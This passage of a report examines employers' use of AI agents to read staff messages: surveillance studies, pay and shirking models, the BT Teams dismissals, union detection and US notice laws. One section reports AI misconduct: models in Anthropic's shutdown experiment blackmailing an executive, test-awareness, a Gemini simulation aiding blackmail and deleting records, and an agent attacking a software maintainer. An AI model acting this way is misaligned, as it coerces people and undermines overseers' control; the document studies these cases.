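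In the first of these experiments, students who thought an AI was watching produced an average of 6.1 ideas, against 8.4 for those with a human observer. When asked for comments on the study, 31% of the AI group criticised the surveillance, compared with 7% of the other group. One flaw was that the human observer came and went and spoke aloud, while the AI stayed in the room and sent text. Schlund and Zitek removed those differences in the next experiment, with 117 students, and the gap narrowed to 6.2 ideas against 7.7.

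The "AI" was a Zoom account that the researchers had set up, and it rebuked the students on schedule regardless of what they had done. One student objected that it "wasn't that accurate, I was trying to write a lot of things". The human's rebuke was also scheduled, but far fewer students faulted the human for it. People seem to assume that a human observer can tell thinking from idling and that a machine can't.

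Schlund and Zitek also asked 107 people to recall being monitored by a person and by an algorithm. They remembered feeling less free under the algorithm and wanting to resist it more. In the last experiment, 814 people imagined selling by phone while either a person or an algorithm analysed a sample of their calls. They expected less autonomy under the algorithm when the purpose was to evaluate them (2.49 against 2.85 on a scale of 1 to 7), but not when it was to help them improve.

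#### The case for it

Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, ran five experiments with 3,499 people in total and found that people accept tracking more readily when no human is involved. In one experiment, 117 students had to choose between two apps that would track them while they took a practice test. Both apps collected the same data and supposedly raised scores by the same amount, but a company analyst handled the data from one and only an algorithm handled the data from the other. About 79% chose the algorithm.

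In one experiment by Raveendhran and Fast, 215 business students compared two job offers from firms that made staff wear badges recording their social interactions. The students were more likely to accept the job where an algorithm controlled the badge (3.5 against 2.7 out of 7). They expected more freedom in that job and worried less that someone would judge them. Raveendhran and Fast argue that the worry about judgment explains the preference. Their statistical analysis is consistent with that, but it can't prove which feeling came first because the students gave their ratings in the same sitting.

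#### What differs

Schlund and Zitek suggest that the purpose of the tracking explains the disagreement, since Raveendhran and Fast mostly studied settings where the data would help the person being tracked. Purpose is part of the explanation, but Raveendhran and Fast also tested its effect. They told some of 1,101 employed adults that the company would use the data for personnel decisions and others that it would not. People disliked the tracking more when the data would be used for personnel decisions, but they preferred the algorithm to the human by similar margins in both cases.

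A better explanation is that the human plays a different role in each set of experiments. In Raveendhran and Fast's, software collects the data either way, and the human is an additional person who can see it. People prefer fewer onlookers. In Schlund and Zitek's, the human replaces the machine as the judge, and people prefer a judge who might make allowances. These preferences are compatible, since someone can object both to a colleague reading her step count and to a machine marking her essay.

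The studies also differ in what was monitored. The devices in Raveendhran and Fast's studies logged things a machine can plausibly measure, such as time spent on a question. In the other set, the machine had to judge ideas or sales calls, which people doubt it can do well. Raveendhran and Fast also offered participants something in return, such as higher test scores or bonuses, whereas Schlund and Zitek's students were scolded.

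If this explanation is right, workers will probably dislike an agent that reads their messages for a manager, both because it judges material that depends heavily on context and because it reports to a person.

The disagreement also matters less than it seems, because surveillance was unpopular in these experiments whether an algorithm or a human did it. Raveendhran and Fast asked 1,063 adults to imagine running a training team at a firm with or without tracking badges. Without tracking, 82% liked their situation, compared with 47% under an algorithm and 40% or 41% under a human analyst. Tracking of any kind lowered the share by at least 35 points, while the choice between algorithm and human changed it by only six or seven. Schlund and Zitek had no unmonitored group, so their experiments can't show how much of the harm comes from surveillance itself.

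An employer that responds to these findings by describing its agent as a coaching tool has to keep that description true. Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if a firm calls surveillance developmental and then uses it to evaluate people. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) describes how Barclays, a British bank, introduced software that measured how long staff worked at their desks. Managers at first received anonymous figures, but the bank later extended the tool to track individuals.

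### What people stop saying

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech or action because somebody may be watching. It is harder to measure than stress because complaints that nobody makes go unrecorded. If Salesforce's chief executive asks Slackbot what upsets his employees and the list gets shorter each month, he can't tell whether they are happier or more careful about what they write.

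The evidence for it among workers is suggestive. Kellogg and colleagues report research in which constant surveillance led people to police their own behaviour. They also report that workers who could see one another's records changed what they did to match their peers. Raveendhran and Fast cite a 2012 study by Ethan Bernstein, based on a field experiment in a factory, for the finding that closely watched employees hide their most innovative techniques from management, which is presumably part of what the managers were watching to learn.

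The students in Schlund and Zitek's experiment are the closest match to office workers in this research, because their task was to come up with ideas. Those who thought an AI was watching wrote down 20% to 27% fewer ideas than the comparison group. This isn't clear evidence of a chilling effect. The comparison group also had an observer, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have written in private, and a lower sense of autonomy didn't explain the shortfall. The students may have found it hard to concentrate.

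The fake AI does show that people can change their behaviour merely because they believe they are being watched. Salesforce's employees might hold back even if their chief executive never asks that question again. At a firm that secretly questions an agent about its staff, people will go on writing freely until somebody finds out. An employer who values candid messages therefore has a reason to keep quiet about reading them, because telling the staff, though fairer, makes them more guarded.

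Ana would keep writing about her project but stop writing about pay, her health and her manager. Her measured performance would stay the same or even improve, and neither the stress scales nor the output counts in the meta-analysis would detect the change. Her co-workers would not find out that the firm underpays them, because they would have learned it by comparing salaries with her.

Some people will move the conversation elsewhere, complaining to a friend on the team over lunch or on a private phone. A new recruit who works from home and knows her colleagues only through Slack may have nobody to complain to. The chilling effect is probably strongest for people like her, though none of these studies tested that.

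### How many employers monitor their staff

In 2022, Siegel and colleagues still cited a 2007 American Management Association survey as the latest representative one on electronic monitoring. It found that about half of American companies monitored their employees. Raveendhran and Fast cite a later survey by the research firm Gartner, in which more than half of 239 large corporations used less traditional kinds of monitoring, such as tracking the content or use of email, social media activity, biometric data, or whom employees met.

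The two figures agree by coincidence. One covered any electronic monitoring, and the other covered newer kinds at companies big enough to afford them. Like the Fortune 500 figure for active agents, both count companies, so they can't give the share of workers affected. Workers can report only the monitoring they know about, so a survey of employers and a survey of their own staff could differ widely even if everyone answered honestly.

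The tools also reach firms that never decided to monitor anyone. In November 2020 Microsoft introduced a "productivity score" in its office programs, with 73 measures that included how often people turned on their cameras in meetings. Every customer with the feature could monitor staff, but only some did. Agents make it even harder to count the firms that monitor staff. The managing director of Ana's firm could truthfully tell a pollster that the firm doesn't monitor email, on a day when several of its managers had asked an agent about their staff. A useful survey would have to ask what managers type into agents as well as what software the firm has bought.

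#### How many workers say they accept it

Polls about acceptance vary even more with their wording. In Gartner's surveys, 10% of employees in 2015 were willing to let their employer track personal data. By 2018 the figure was 30%, and it was another 20 points higher, at 50%, when the question added that the employer was open about the purpose.

The poll most relevant to messages comes from Qualtrics, which sells tools for measuring employee experience. According to *A surprisingly high number of workers say they’re okay with their employer* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), the company asked 1,000 office workers whether they would voluntarily give their employer access to the text of their work emails and instant messages to help find and fix problems for employees. Some 43% answered "probably yes" or "definitely yes", just under a third were against, and the rest said "maybe". Qualtrics said support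 was well above what personnel managers had predicted.

The question described a voluntary practice meant to help employees, and Qualtrics's chief workplace psychologist, Benjamin Granger, was talking about anonymous data that nobody could trace to one person. Employees who said yes to that did not agree to let Ana's manager ask who may need cover next spring. Their answers do suggest that an employer who wants to learn about morale from messages could get permission from a good part of the staff. Granger recommends starting gradually, with transparency and permission.

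### What monitoring is good for

Monitoring can improve performance in some cases even if its average effect is zero. *A study on the positive and negative effects of different supervisor monitoring* summarises experiments in which people did more work when somebody monitored the task, and others in which close monitoring gave employees a clearer idea of their role, alongside studies that found losses of autonomy and creativity. In one of the three field experiments in Siegel and colleagues' collection, airline captains cut their fuel use, particularly when they had a target to meet. Few office jobs have a single outcome like fuel use, which an instrument can measure fairly and nearly everyone wants to reduce.

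Software that reads messages can also help people sooner. Kellogg and colleagues describe Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors. Its software learned that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict that somebody needed emergency help. By moving such messages to the front of the queue, the charity cut the wait for the people at highest risk from 120 seconds to 39. This did not require judging the counsellors. The software read messages to help the people who wrote them, as an agent does when it finds a customer's unanswered complaint.

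#### Security

The strongest argument for monitoring particular employees is that some of them steal or leak. Gelman and colleagues, who reviewed 120 sources, argue that workplace surveillance should target insider threats, meaning people who misuse access their employer gave them or who cause damage by mistake. They cite a report by the security company DTEX that 15% of departing employees took sensitive intellectual property with them. DTEX sells software to prevent such theft, and the figure does not measure how well monitoring works. But if the true rate is even half that, an employer has good reason to look for theft.

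It has much less reason to look at everybody. Suppose 100 people leave Ana's firm in a year, 15 of them take files and nobody else does, and an agent is right 90% of the time about both the guilty and the innocent.

- If the firm checks only the 100 leavers, the agent flags 13 or 14 of the people who took files and 8 or 9 who didn't, so about six flags in ten are correct.
- If the firm checks all 1,000 staff, the agent flags the same 13 or 14 people along with about 98 innocent ones, so about one flag in eight is correct.

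The narrow search catches just as many thieves and flags far fewer innocent people. Gelman and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a different reason, warning that tools that raise too many alerts can bury the important ones. In this case, the same design serves both privacy and security. The agent would examine file transfers by employees who have given notice, and it wouldn't need to read anyone's messages about a pregnancy.

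That convenient result depends on knowing where to look. People who intend to steal don't always resign first, and Gelman and colleagues describe one type of insider who stays calm and waits for an opportunity. The narrow search would miss such a person, and the broad one might well too.

#### Fairer appraisal

Supporters also hope that software will judge people more fairly than managers. Managers have favourites and forget earlier work, while an agent could review a whole year of it. The pharmacist's case is the best support for this argument. Duong saw patients with chronic conditions, many of whom spoke little English, and she often had to bring in an interpreter. The clinic's figures showed that her appointments were long, and an agent that had read her notes could have told her managers why.

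There is little evidence yet that this would happen, though it would be an improvement on a stopwatch. Schlund and Zitek cite research showing that people often think algorithms are less biased than humans, but that research concerns perception, not accuracy. Kellogg and colleagues give examples of software repeating the prejudices in its data, including discriminatory customer ratings. An agent that reads office messages would draw on what colleagues write about one another. If they thank the men on the team by name but take the women's help for granted, the agent's summary of who contributes will reproduce that bias.

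Siegel and colleagues did not measure whether appraisals were fair, so their disappointing performance results are not evidence against this benefit. Researchers could test it by having an agent and a manager appraise the same people, then asking someone who knows the work but not the names to judge which appraisals were more accurate.

### From counting to reading

None of the experiments above used an agent that understands what people write, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to one. Schlund and Zitek note that they ran theirs before the public release of ChatGPT, and that people's reactions may change as the technology does.

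Of workers' reactions to monitoring, AI agents are most likely to change the reaction to being misunderstood. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European online freelancers in three rounds. They argue that loss of context, when software judges an action without its circumstances, is an overlooked influence on whether workers obey surveillance, work around it or resist it. A keystroke counter records only that an engineer typed nothing on Tuesday, while a language model that reads her messages can see that she was at a funeral. If people resent algorithms mainly for misreading them, a good agent might provoke less resentment than a keystroke counter.

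But a machine that can interpret more can also embarrass people more. Raveendhran and Fast attribute the appeal of algorithms to their apparent inability to judge, and that appeal seems unlikely to last once an algorithm can write a paragraph about somebody's attitude. The Associated Press account that includes Duong's story also describes Arianna Anaya, who taught a college writing class and discovered that an administrator was reading the personal essays her students had uploaded. The problem was that the administrator understood what the students had written, whereas a count of the essays would have done them no harm.

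The finding about performance applies least to AI agents. Siegel and colleagues asked, in effect, whether people work harder when they are watched, but the case for agents rests much more on what managers can learn. A chief executive who discovers that half the company is angry about a broken expenses system can fix it, and output may rise although nobody is trying any harder. The meta-analysis doesn't rule out this kind of gain, but it doesn't support an employer who assumes it either.

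The harm to well-being probably carries over where staff know about the agent and expect it to affect their pay or jobs. Experiments, workplace surveys and people's recollections all link monitoring to a weaker sense of control over one's work, and that effect doesn't depend on whether the employer counts keystrokes or reads sentences. The size of the harm is less certain, because the figures for stress come largely from jobs in which a system scored people all day. An agent that a manager consults once a month may weigh on people much less, or may worry them more because they never know when the manager has consulted it.

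The larger gap is in what the research measured. A worker who doesn't know that her manager questions an agent about her can't feel stressed by it, lose satisfaction because of it or retaliate. Judged by the meta-analysis's four outcomes, secret surveillance would look like the most harmless kind. If Ana's manager learned about her pregnancy from the staffing agent and quietly gave the promotion to someone else, she might still report high satisfaction and low stress that day. To detect that harm, researchers would have to compare the pay and promotions of people whose managers could question an agent with those of similar people whose managers couldn't, and the employer holds all of those records.

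## How knowledge of messages becomes leverage

Leverage is an advantage in bargaining or discipline that one side gains from knowing more about the other. If Ana's manager learns from the staffing agent that she is pregnant and promotes someone else for that reason, he has used what he knows against her. Leverage often comes with a loss of privacy, but either can happen without the other.

An IT administrator who comes across Ana's email to Ben while repairing the mail server, and tells nobody, has intruded slightly on her privacy. He gains no leverage, because he has no say over her pay or her job. Her manager can gain leverage without any intrusion. If Ana chooses to announce in the company-wide channel that she has bought a house five minutes from the office and plans to live there until she retires, her manager learns that a poor pay rise is unlikely to drive her away.

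A firm can also gain leverage over a group without learning anything about any one member. If the agent reports that recruiters are writing to the firm's engineers half as often as last year, the firm can offer every engineer a smaller rise. The random noise that would hide Ana's score in a team average would barely obscure a change like that across several hundred people. Protections designed for individuals therefore do little for a group's bargaining position. *Your boss is watching*, an article on workplace monitoring reprinted by beSpacific, suggests that the effect on relations between workers and managers may matter even more than the effect on privacy.

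Employees can gain leverage in the same way. The woman in Korn Ferry's story who asked an assistant about herself and got her own salary review learned something useful for her next pay negotiation. But the employer usually knows more to begin with, and it decides what the agent may read.

### Pay

Suppose each engineer at Ana's firm does work worth $100,000 a year and could earn $60,000 or $70,000 elsewhere, with equal probability. The firm doesn't know which engineers could earn the higher amount. It makes each engineer one offer, which they accept if it at least matches what they could earn elsewhere.

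- If it offers everyone 60, half of them leave. It makes 40 on each of the others, an average of 20 per engineer.
- If it offers everyone 70, they all stay and it makes 30 on each.

The firm therefore pays everyone 70. Engineers who could earn only 60 elsewhere get 10 more than they would have settled for, because the firm cannot tell them apart from their colleagues. If the firm reads their messages and learns what each person could earn elsewhere, it pays half of them 60 and half 70. The average wage falls to 65, and the firm's profit rises from 30 to 35 per engineer. Output is unchanged, so the firm's gain comes entirely from the pay of the engineers with the worst alternatives.

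Ana's messages contain plenty of evidence about her other job options. If she turned the recruiter down or mentioned that she couldn't face a new job with a baby due, an agent could reasonably guess that she would stay for less.

The firm can profit from an imperfect guess. When the agent labels an engineer as having the worse alternative and is right with probability p, an offer of 60 makes the firm 40p on average, while an offer of 70 makes it 30. The low offer is therefore more profitable when p exceeds 0.75. With an agent that is right 90% of the time about everyone, average profit rises from 30 to 33, which is most of the gain that perfect knowledge would bring. But the firm also offers only 60 to one in ten of the engineers who could earn 70 elsewhere. They leave, although each was worth 30 more to the firm than it would have had to pay them.

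Better information can also save jobs. If each engineer's work were worth only 75, a firm that couldn't tell them apart would do best to offer everyone 60 and lose half of them. An informed firm would pay that half 70 and keep them, gaining 5 on each. That gain is real, but it all goes to the firm, since those engineers could have earned 70 anyway.

The closest documented practice is in ride-hailing. The legal scholar Veena Dubal uses the term algorithmic wage discrimination for software that pays people different rates for broadly similar work, based on data about each worker, their location and current demand. She studied drivers in California, who often could not predict or explain what a trip would pay. A ride-hailing company sets pay for each trip, so it can keep testing what a driver will accept. Ana's employer reviews her salary once a year and would find it awkward to cut it. But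 it can easily give her a 1% raise when it gives a colleague 4%, and the difference compounds. Dubal's evidence from platform work shows that companies personalise pay when they can, but it doesn't show that any company has yet done so by reading office messages.

### Detection and the wage needed to deter shirking

A second model, in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984), offers an explanation for why some people cannot find work even when they would accept less than the going wage. In the model, employers cannot observe effort without cost, so they use the threat of dismissal to discourage shirking. That threat works only if the job is better than what the worker would have after losing it, so employers pay more than they need to fill the post. At those wages they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes workers fear dismissal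 even more.

In lecture notes on the model, Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, gives the condition under which workers will not shirk:

w ≥ z + e + (r + bN/(N − L)) × e/q

Here w is the wage, z is income while unemployed, and e is the cost of effort, expressed in money. N is the number of people who want work and L is the number who have it. The annual rates are r, the discount rate on future income; b, the rate at which jobs end for reasons unrelated to shirking; and q, the rate at which employers detect shirkers.

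Shirkers save e a year and lose the job at rate q, so the threat of dismissal works only if the job is worth at least e/q more to the worker than unemployment. The bracket converts that amount into yearly pay. It grows when jobs end often or when unemployed people quickly find new ones, because both make the present job less worth keeping.

Suppose z = 40, e = 10, r = 0.05, b = 0.15 and the unemployment rate is 5%. Then N/(N − L) is 20 and the bracket is 3.05.

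- If employers take a year on average to notice a shirker, q = 1 and the wage must be at least 50 + 30.5 = 80.5.
- If an agent that reads messages and project files cuts this to six months, q = 2 and the wage need only be 50 + 15.25 = 65.25.

In the model, the wage that keeps people working drops by 19%, and they work exactly as hard as before. This could reconcile the model with Siegel and colleagues' finding that monitoring does not improve performance. Their meta-analysis did not cover pay, so it could not have shown whether employers got the same effort for less money.

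The calculation holds unemployment fixed. In the full model, cheaper labour leads firms to hire more people, which helps those without a job and pushes the required wage partway back up. Someone who cares most about the unemployed could therefore welcome better monitoring.

In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, employers never accuse the wrong person, but an agent will. If honest workers are also dismissed at some rate f, working hard protects them less, and deterrence depends on the gap between f and q, the rate at which shirkers are caught. An agent that catches twice as many shirkers but also gets many honest workers dismissed for a quiet week could force the firm to pay higher wages than before. The model also fits some jobs better than others, since messages may show whether a salesperson is calling customers but are a poor guide to whether an engineer is thinking.

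### Searching old messages for a reason to dismiss

In January 2025 BT, a British telecoms company, received a report that staff at its Dundee contact centre were misusing Teams. According to *Mr J Caird v British Telecommunications Plc*, a judgment of the Employment Tribunals (Scotland), BT's investigators then searched the messages staff had sent between 1 October 2024 and 9 January 2025 for any language that appeared to be of concern. The company dismissed twelve people.

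Jack Caird had worked there since 2019, and the search turned up three of his chats. In one he had used "Arab" as an insult for a colleague who supported the football club Dundee United. People in Dundee call the club's supporters Arabs. In another he had complained that Islamophobia Awareness Month lasted a whole month, and someone else had replied with a remark about bombing. In the third he had said he would visit Auschwitz while in Poland, and a colleague had made a tasteless joke.

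Caird's line manager showed him the messages in a 15-minute online meeting, asked him nothing about them and recommended that BT treat the case as gross misconduct. The manager who dismissed him accepted the football explanation but faulted him for not reporting his colleagues' jokes. BT had never charged him with that, and its policies did not tell staff that failing to report a colleague could be misconduct. The manager who heard his appeal revived the football charge. The dismissing and appeal managers both overlooked the message in which he had objected to "a full month", although it supported his account and was in the investigators' report.

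The tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unfair and awarded him £10,926.46, with no deduction for his own conduct. BT had encouraged staff to use Teams since the pandemic and had never told them to avoid informal chat on it. It had not trained them to use the platform properly either (Vioque, 2026, *BT To Pay £58K To Staff Members Fired Over Chat Remarks*). Two of the others, Khokhar and Miller, also won. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) reports awards of £26,396 and £31,553 and a finding that the managers had approached the matter with "a completely closed mind".

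Nothing in the Caird judgment suggests that an AI agent found these messages. The only AI it mentions is Copilot, which summarised the appeal hearing. An agent might have served Caird better than his managers did, because it would have read the whole chat and could have known the nickname. But BT searched only after a complaint, and an employer with an agent doesn't need to wait for a complaint before searching.

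That makes it easier to choose a person first and then look for an offence. If one in 10,000 of a typical employee's messages would look like misconduct when quoted alone, Ana's 30,000 a year include about three of them, and 95% of people who write as much as she does will have written at least one. If her employer wants to dismiss her because she is pregnant, it cannot lawfully give that reason, but it will very probably find a joke or a complaint to cite instead. The rule against offensive messages may be reasonable and accurately applied, but it is unfair to search only the people the employer already wants to dismiss.

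A tribunal can catch a pretext for dismissal, as it did at BT, where the managers' reasons did not hold up under questioning. Caird was out of his BT job for the roughly nine months this took, and unemployed for some of that time. In most American states an employer needs no reason to dismiss someone, so searching an employee's messages is more useful there for answering a later claim that the true reason was illegal.

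Courts have also resisted employers' use of messages from outside work systems. Excello Law's *When is an employer justified in dismissing an employee?* describes a case in which an employer took disciplinary action over private WhatsApp messages, which entitled the employee to resign and claim constructive dismissal. The law firm DAC Beachcroft describes another case, in which employers had obtained messages that let them "rove through several years" of a former employee's daily life. The High Court refused to throw out her claim for misuse of private information.

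### Detecting collective action early

Workers who organise gain leverage because losing them all at once costs the employer more than losing them one at a time. Suppose replacing one engineer would cost a firm $20,000, but losing all ten engineers on a team at once would cost $600,000 because nobody would be left to finish the product. Acting separately, the ten can threaten losses of only $200,000, so preventing them from acting together is worth up to $400,000 to the firm.

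Collective action is easiest to prevent at the start. When Ana and two colleagues are comparing salaries in a group message, the firm could promote the most persuasive of them, move another to a different team and wait for the discussion to end. Once nine people have signed a letter, these steps are unlikely to work.

Employers looked for early signs of union organising before they had AI agents. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, ranked its stores on a heat map by how likely they were to unionise, using measures such as staff turnover and distance to the nearest union office. That year Vice reported that people at Amazon were collecting posts from its delivery drivers' closed Facebook groups, including posts about planned strikes. Amazon said that one team had done this and had since stopped. In 2019 Google staff accused the company of building a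 browser tool to spot organising, because the tool flagged calendar events with more than 100 guests or 10 rooms. Google replied that the tool only reminded people not to send mass invitations.

The Amazon case comes closest to what an agent could do, because it involved reading what workers wrote to one another. People had to find the groups, join them and copy the posts, but at Ana's firm the messages are already indexed. Jeong and colleagues list interest in labour unions among the things a company's agent might report.

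American law forbids employers to spy on union activity, but an agent can reveal organising to a manager who never meant to look for it. He might ask the agent a normal question, such as what the engineers are unhappy about this month. If the agent answers that several of them think they are underpaid and have begun sharing pay figures, he has learned that they might organise. He may then raise their pay, which gives them what they wanted but leaves them less able to win a raise next time, because he found out before they had settled on a demand.

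### Knowledge that passes into the agent

Part of Ana's bargaining power comes from what only she knows, such as why the billing system fails at the end of the month. Suppose her work is worth 100 a year and a replacement would work at half speed for the first six months. Losing her would cost the firm 25, so it would pay up to that much more to keep her for the year. If the agent has read her old messages and can answer the replacement's questions, the slow period might last only two months. Losing her would then cost the firm about 8, and that would be the most she could gain by threatening to leave.

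An employee who understands her firm's billing system can lose bargaining power when an AI agent can search her messages to help her colleagues. Becoming secretive won't restore it, because the agent can still search what she wrote years ago. It is hard to say that she has lost privacy, since the messages are about work and the firm has every right to want its billing system to survive her departure. Her colleagues benefit, and she can take a holiday without anyone ringing her. The agent also gives her access to everyone else's knowledge, which may make her work more valuable to the firm, but her bargaining power can fall even as that value rises.

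Products now do some of this by design. *Anthropic's @Claude Enters Workplace As A Slack Channel Coworker* (Montti, 2026) describes an agent that joins Slack channels, remembers the conversations and takes on work that people used to do. *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (Irish Times, 2026) reports growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI collect the information. Google's purchase of Spirit's archive and Meta's recording of its staff's computers put the same knowledge into models that other firms could use.

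The sociologist Karen Levy found that monitoring lorry drivers moved their knowledge of the road and of their own bodies into company databases, which managers could then use to challenge a driver's account, according to an essay in the Australian journal Overland. The essay adds that work under surveillance becomes more cumbersome and easier to hand to someone else. An office offers more of this material than a lorry does, because so much office knowledge is already written down. How much of it an agent can use is uncertain, partly because employees leave some things out of their messages. An employee may know, for example, that the billing system fails because of a supplier that colleagues avoid naming in writing out of politeness.

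### When the agent itself holds the leverage

An agent with access to email could also use what it reads for its own ends. Anthropic tested this in 2025 in an experiment called *Agentic Misalignment*, which gave models from several developers control of a fictional company's email account. From the messages, a model could learn that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96% of the time.

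The objection that researchers build such simulations to get a result is strong here, because they put the secret, the threat of shutdown and the deadline in a small set of emails and left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown. The experiment still shows that the models could find a damaging fact in ordinary correspondence, recognize how to use it and draft a competent threat, though nobody had told them to look for such a fact. A real firm's thirty million messages certainly mention affairs, illnesses and debts, but an agent would rarely have any motive to use them.

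Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on this evaluation, meaning none of them ever resorts to blackmail. But Anthropic distrusted Haiku 4.5's result at the time. In the model's documentation, which Willison quotes, it called the scenarios "exotic" and declined to publish full results. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and might have suspected it even when it didn't say so.

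Later work gives more reason for optimism. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mainly from the text models learn from before safety training, and that its safety training at the time was mostly chat without tool use. Training a model to resist scenarios very like the test cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well, which is more reassuring because those conversations looked nothing like the test. Anthropic still says it cannot rule out scenarios in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

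Those results cover threats that a model makes on its own initiative. Lynch and colleagues describe a simulation from 2026 in which Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote. In another, it went through the synced files of a user's former wife to build a dossier for a divorce settlement, then cleared the paper trail. These individual cases don't show how often this happens, but they matter more for an office than the famous experiment because people are more likely than agents to have a motive to blackmail a colleague.

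In the one real incident of an agent putting pressure on a person, an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, to make him reverse his decision to reject its code. An agent with access to his work email would have had more material to use against him.

### Whether workers could gain as well

Defenders of these tools have three good replies, each strongest in a different kind of labour market. One is that the tools let good workers prove their worth. Suppose half the engineers do work worth 80 and half do work worth 120. Competing employers will pay everyone 100 if they can't tell the two groups apart, and 80 or 120 if they can. The better engineers then gain 20, the others lose 20 and the average stays the same, which many people would consider fairer than equal pay.

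Whether an agent's knowledge of messages gives the employer leverage depends on what the agent learns. Evidence of an employee's good work can raise her pay, but if the agent learns the lowest pay she would accept, her employer has a reason to pay exactly that. The same messages contain both kinds of information. Only her current employer can search them, so a rival firm cannot use the evidence of her worth to make her an offer. Without a rival offer, her employer has little reason to pay her more, even if it knows how good her work is.

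Workers also have agents. Ana can ask one what engineers earn elsewhere, and have it collect a year of her achievements from her mailbox and draft a request for a pay rise. This could matter a great deal, because the first pay model assumed that the firm makes one offer and the engineer takes it or leaves it. If both sides instead knew everything and split the difference, the engineer with an alternative of 60 would earn 80 and the one with 70 would earn 85. The average would be 82.5, well above the 70 that an uninformed firm paid. Being able to negotiate is therefore worth more to Ana than keeping her secrets. Engineers can often negotiate when their skills are scarce, but contact-centre staff usually can't.

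However, her agent can read only what she is allowed to read, while the firm decides what its own agent can read, which may be every mailbox. If she uses the assistant her employer provides, the firm also keeps a record of her preparation.

Competition between employers is the best protection in the model, because a firm that exploits what it reads can lose its staff. If another firm also valued Ana's work at 100 and bid for her, her alternative would be close to 100 and her employer would have almost nothing left to take. The leverage is therefore greatest over people with few alternatives. The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre at an American university, points out that a slow labour market, a shortage of local jobs or the spread of monitoring to every employer can make it hard to go elsewhere. It adds that the freedom to change jobs, if accepted as a justification, would excuse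 almost any practice. Workers also cannot leave in protest at something they don't know about.

### Why the documented cases are mostly dismissals

As of September 2026, Illingworth knew of no proven case of an employer reading what someone had typed into an enterprise AI tool and disciplining them for it. Some cases come close. Clifford Chance's *Workplace investigations quarterly review edition 6* (2026) describes an Australian ruling that upheld the dismissal of a man whose heavy use of AI to write hostile messages during an investigation had made him "ungovernable". He had sent those messages to his employer, so nobody needed to read his prompts. In a London harassment case, a woman with no lawyer, whose first language was Greek, used ChatGPT to write her witness statement, and the other side objected to this, among other things.

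Lawyers expect prompts to become evidence. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* gives the example of an employee who asks ChatGPT for "a playbook to pursue a discrimination claim" against a manager. The employer could later use the prompt to suggest that the employee had made up the claim.

Dismissals are also the easiest kind of leverage to document, because an employer who dismisses someone over a message normally has to show them the message, and a tribunal may then publish it. Employers don't have to explain a smaller pay rise. Employees who never formed a union can't know that a well-timed promotion stopped them, and what the public knows about Whole Foods and Amazon comes from journalists. The lack of a proven case is therefore some evidence that employers don't routinely punish people for their prompts, but it is very little evidence either way about whether prompts affect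 pay.

Employees' prompts may matter more for setting pay than for discipline. Few employees would tell a colleague in writing that they would stay for a 2% rise, but Ana might ask Copilot for the smallest rise worth accepting with a baby on the way. Her question would give the firm the one number missing from its pay model, and the firm could then offer her 2% with no need to discipline her.

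## Notice and consent, chiefly in United States law

When American employees object that their employer reads their messages, the employer usually replies that they agreed to it. The argument has four steps:

- The firm told its staff that it may monitor their messages.
- They kept using its email and chat.
- They therefore consented.
- The firm may therefore read what they write.

Suppose Ana's firm is in New York, and she signed a notice of this kind when it hired her in 2023, three years before it set up the staffing agent. The argument that by signing she consented to the agent reading her email has gaps at every step. But it matters less than it seems to, because American courts have often let employers read email without any consent.

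### What the notice must cover

The New York State Senate's *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring; prior notice required* (2022) requires private employers that monitor email, calls or internet use to give new staff written notice, get their acknowledgment and post the notice at work. Connecticut has regulated monitoring since 1998 and rewrote its rules in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of Employees* (2026), in force since 1 October. Delaware's rule is in the Delaware Code's *Employment Practices*. Maine's took effect on 29 July 2026, according to the Maine Department of Labor's *Maine State Labor Standards* (2026).

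| State | When staff get notice | What the notice must cover | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | At hiring, plus a posted notice | That all calls, email and internet use may be monitored | Up to $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 |
| Connecticut | Before monitoring starts; a posted notice is enough | The types of monitoring and where on the premises they may occur | Up to $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 |
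| Delaware | Once, with acknowledgment, or on each day of use | The monitoring policy or activity | $100 per violation |
| Maine | At the job interview, before surveillance starts and once a year | That the employer engages in surveillance | $100 to $500 per violation |

New York law requires employers to warn employees of monitoring "at any and all times and by any lawful means". A firm that only checks for viruses could give the same notice as one that ranks its engineers by how likely they are to resign. The law requires notice at hiring but not when the tools change, so the notice Ana signed in 2023 probably still satisfies it.

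Connecticut's requirement to name locations suits cameras better than agents. Ana sometimes works from home, and the index of her mail is in a Microsoft data centre, so it is unclear which location her employer would name, or whether the agent reads her mail on the employer's premises at all. Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026) advises employers that AI note-takers, chatbots and performance tools may call for new notices. A notice can be as brief as the Connecticut Department of Labor's sample poster, which is a list of items such as "Telephone", "Computer" and "Radio". The poster doesn't mention locations, so it presumably predates the change. Connecticut also lets an employer monitor without notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect illegal conduct or a hostile workplace and monitoring may produce evidence.

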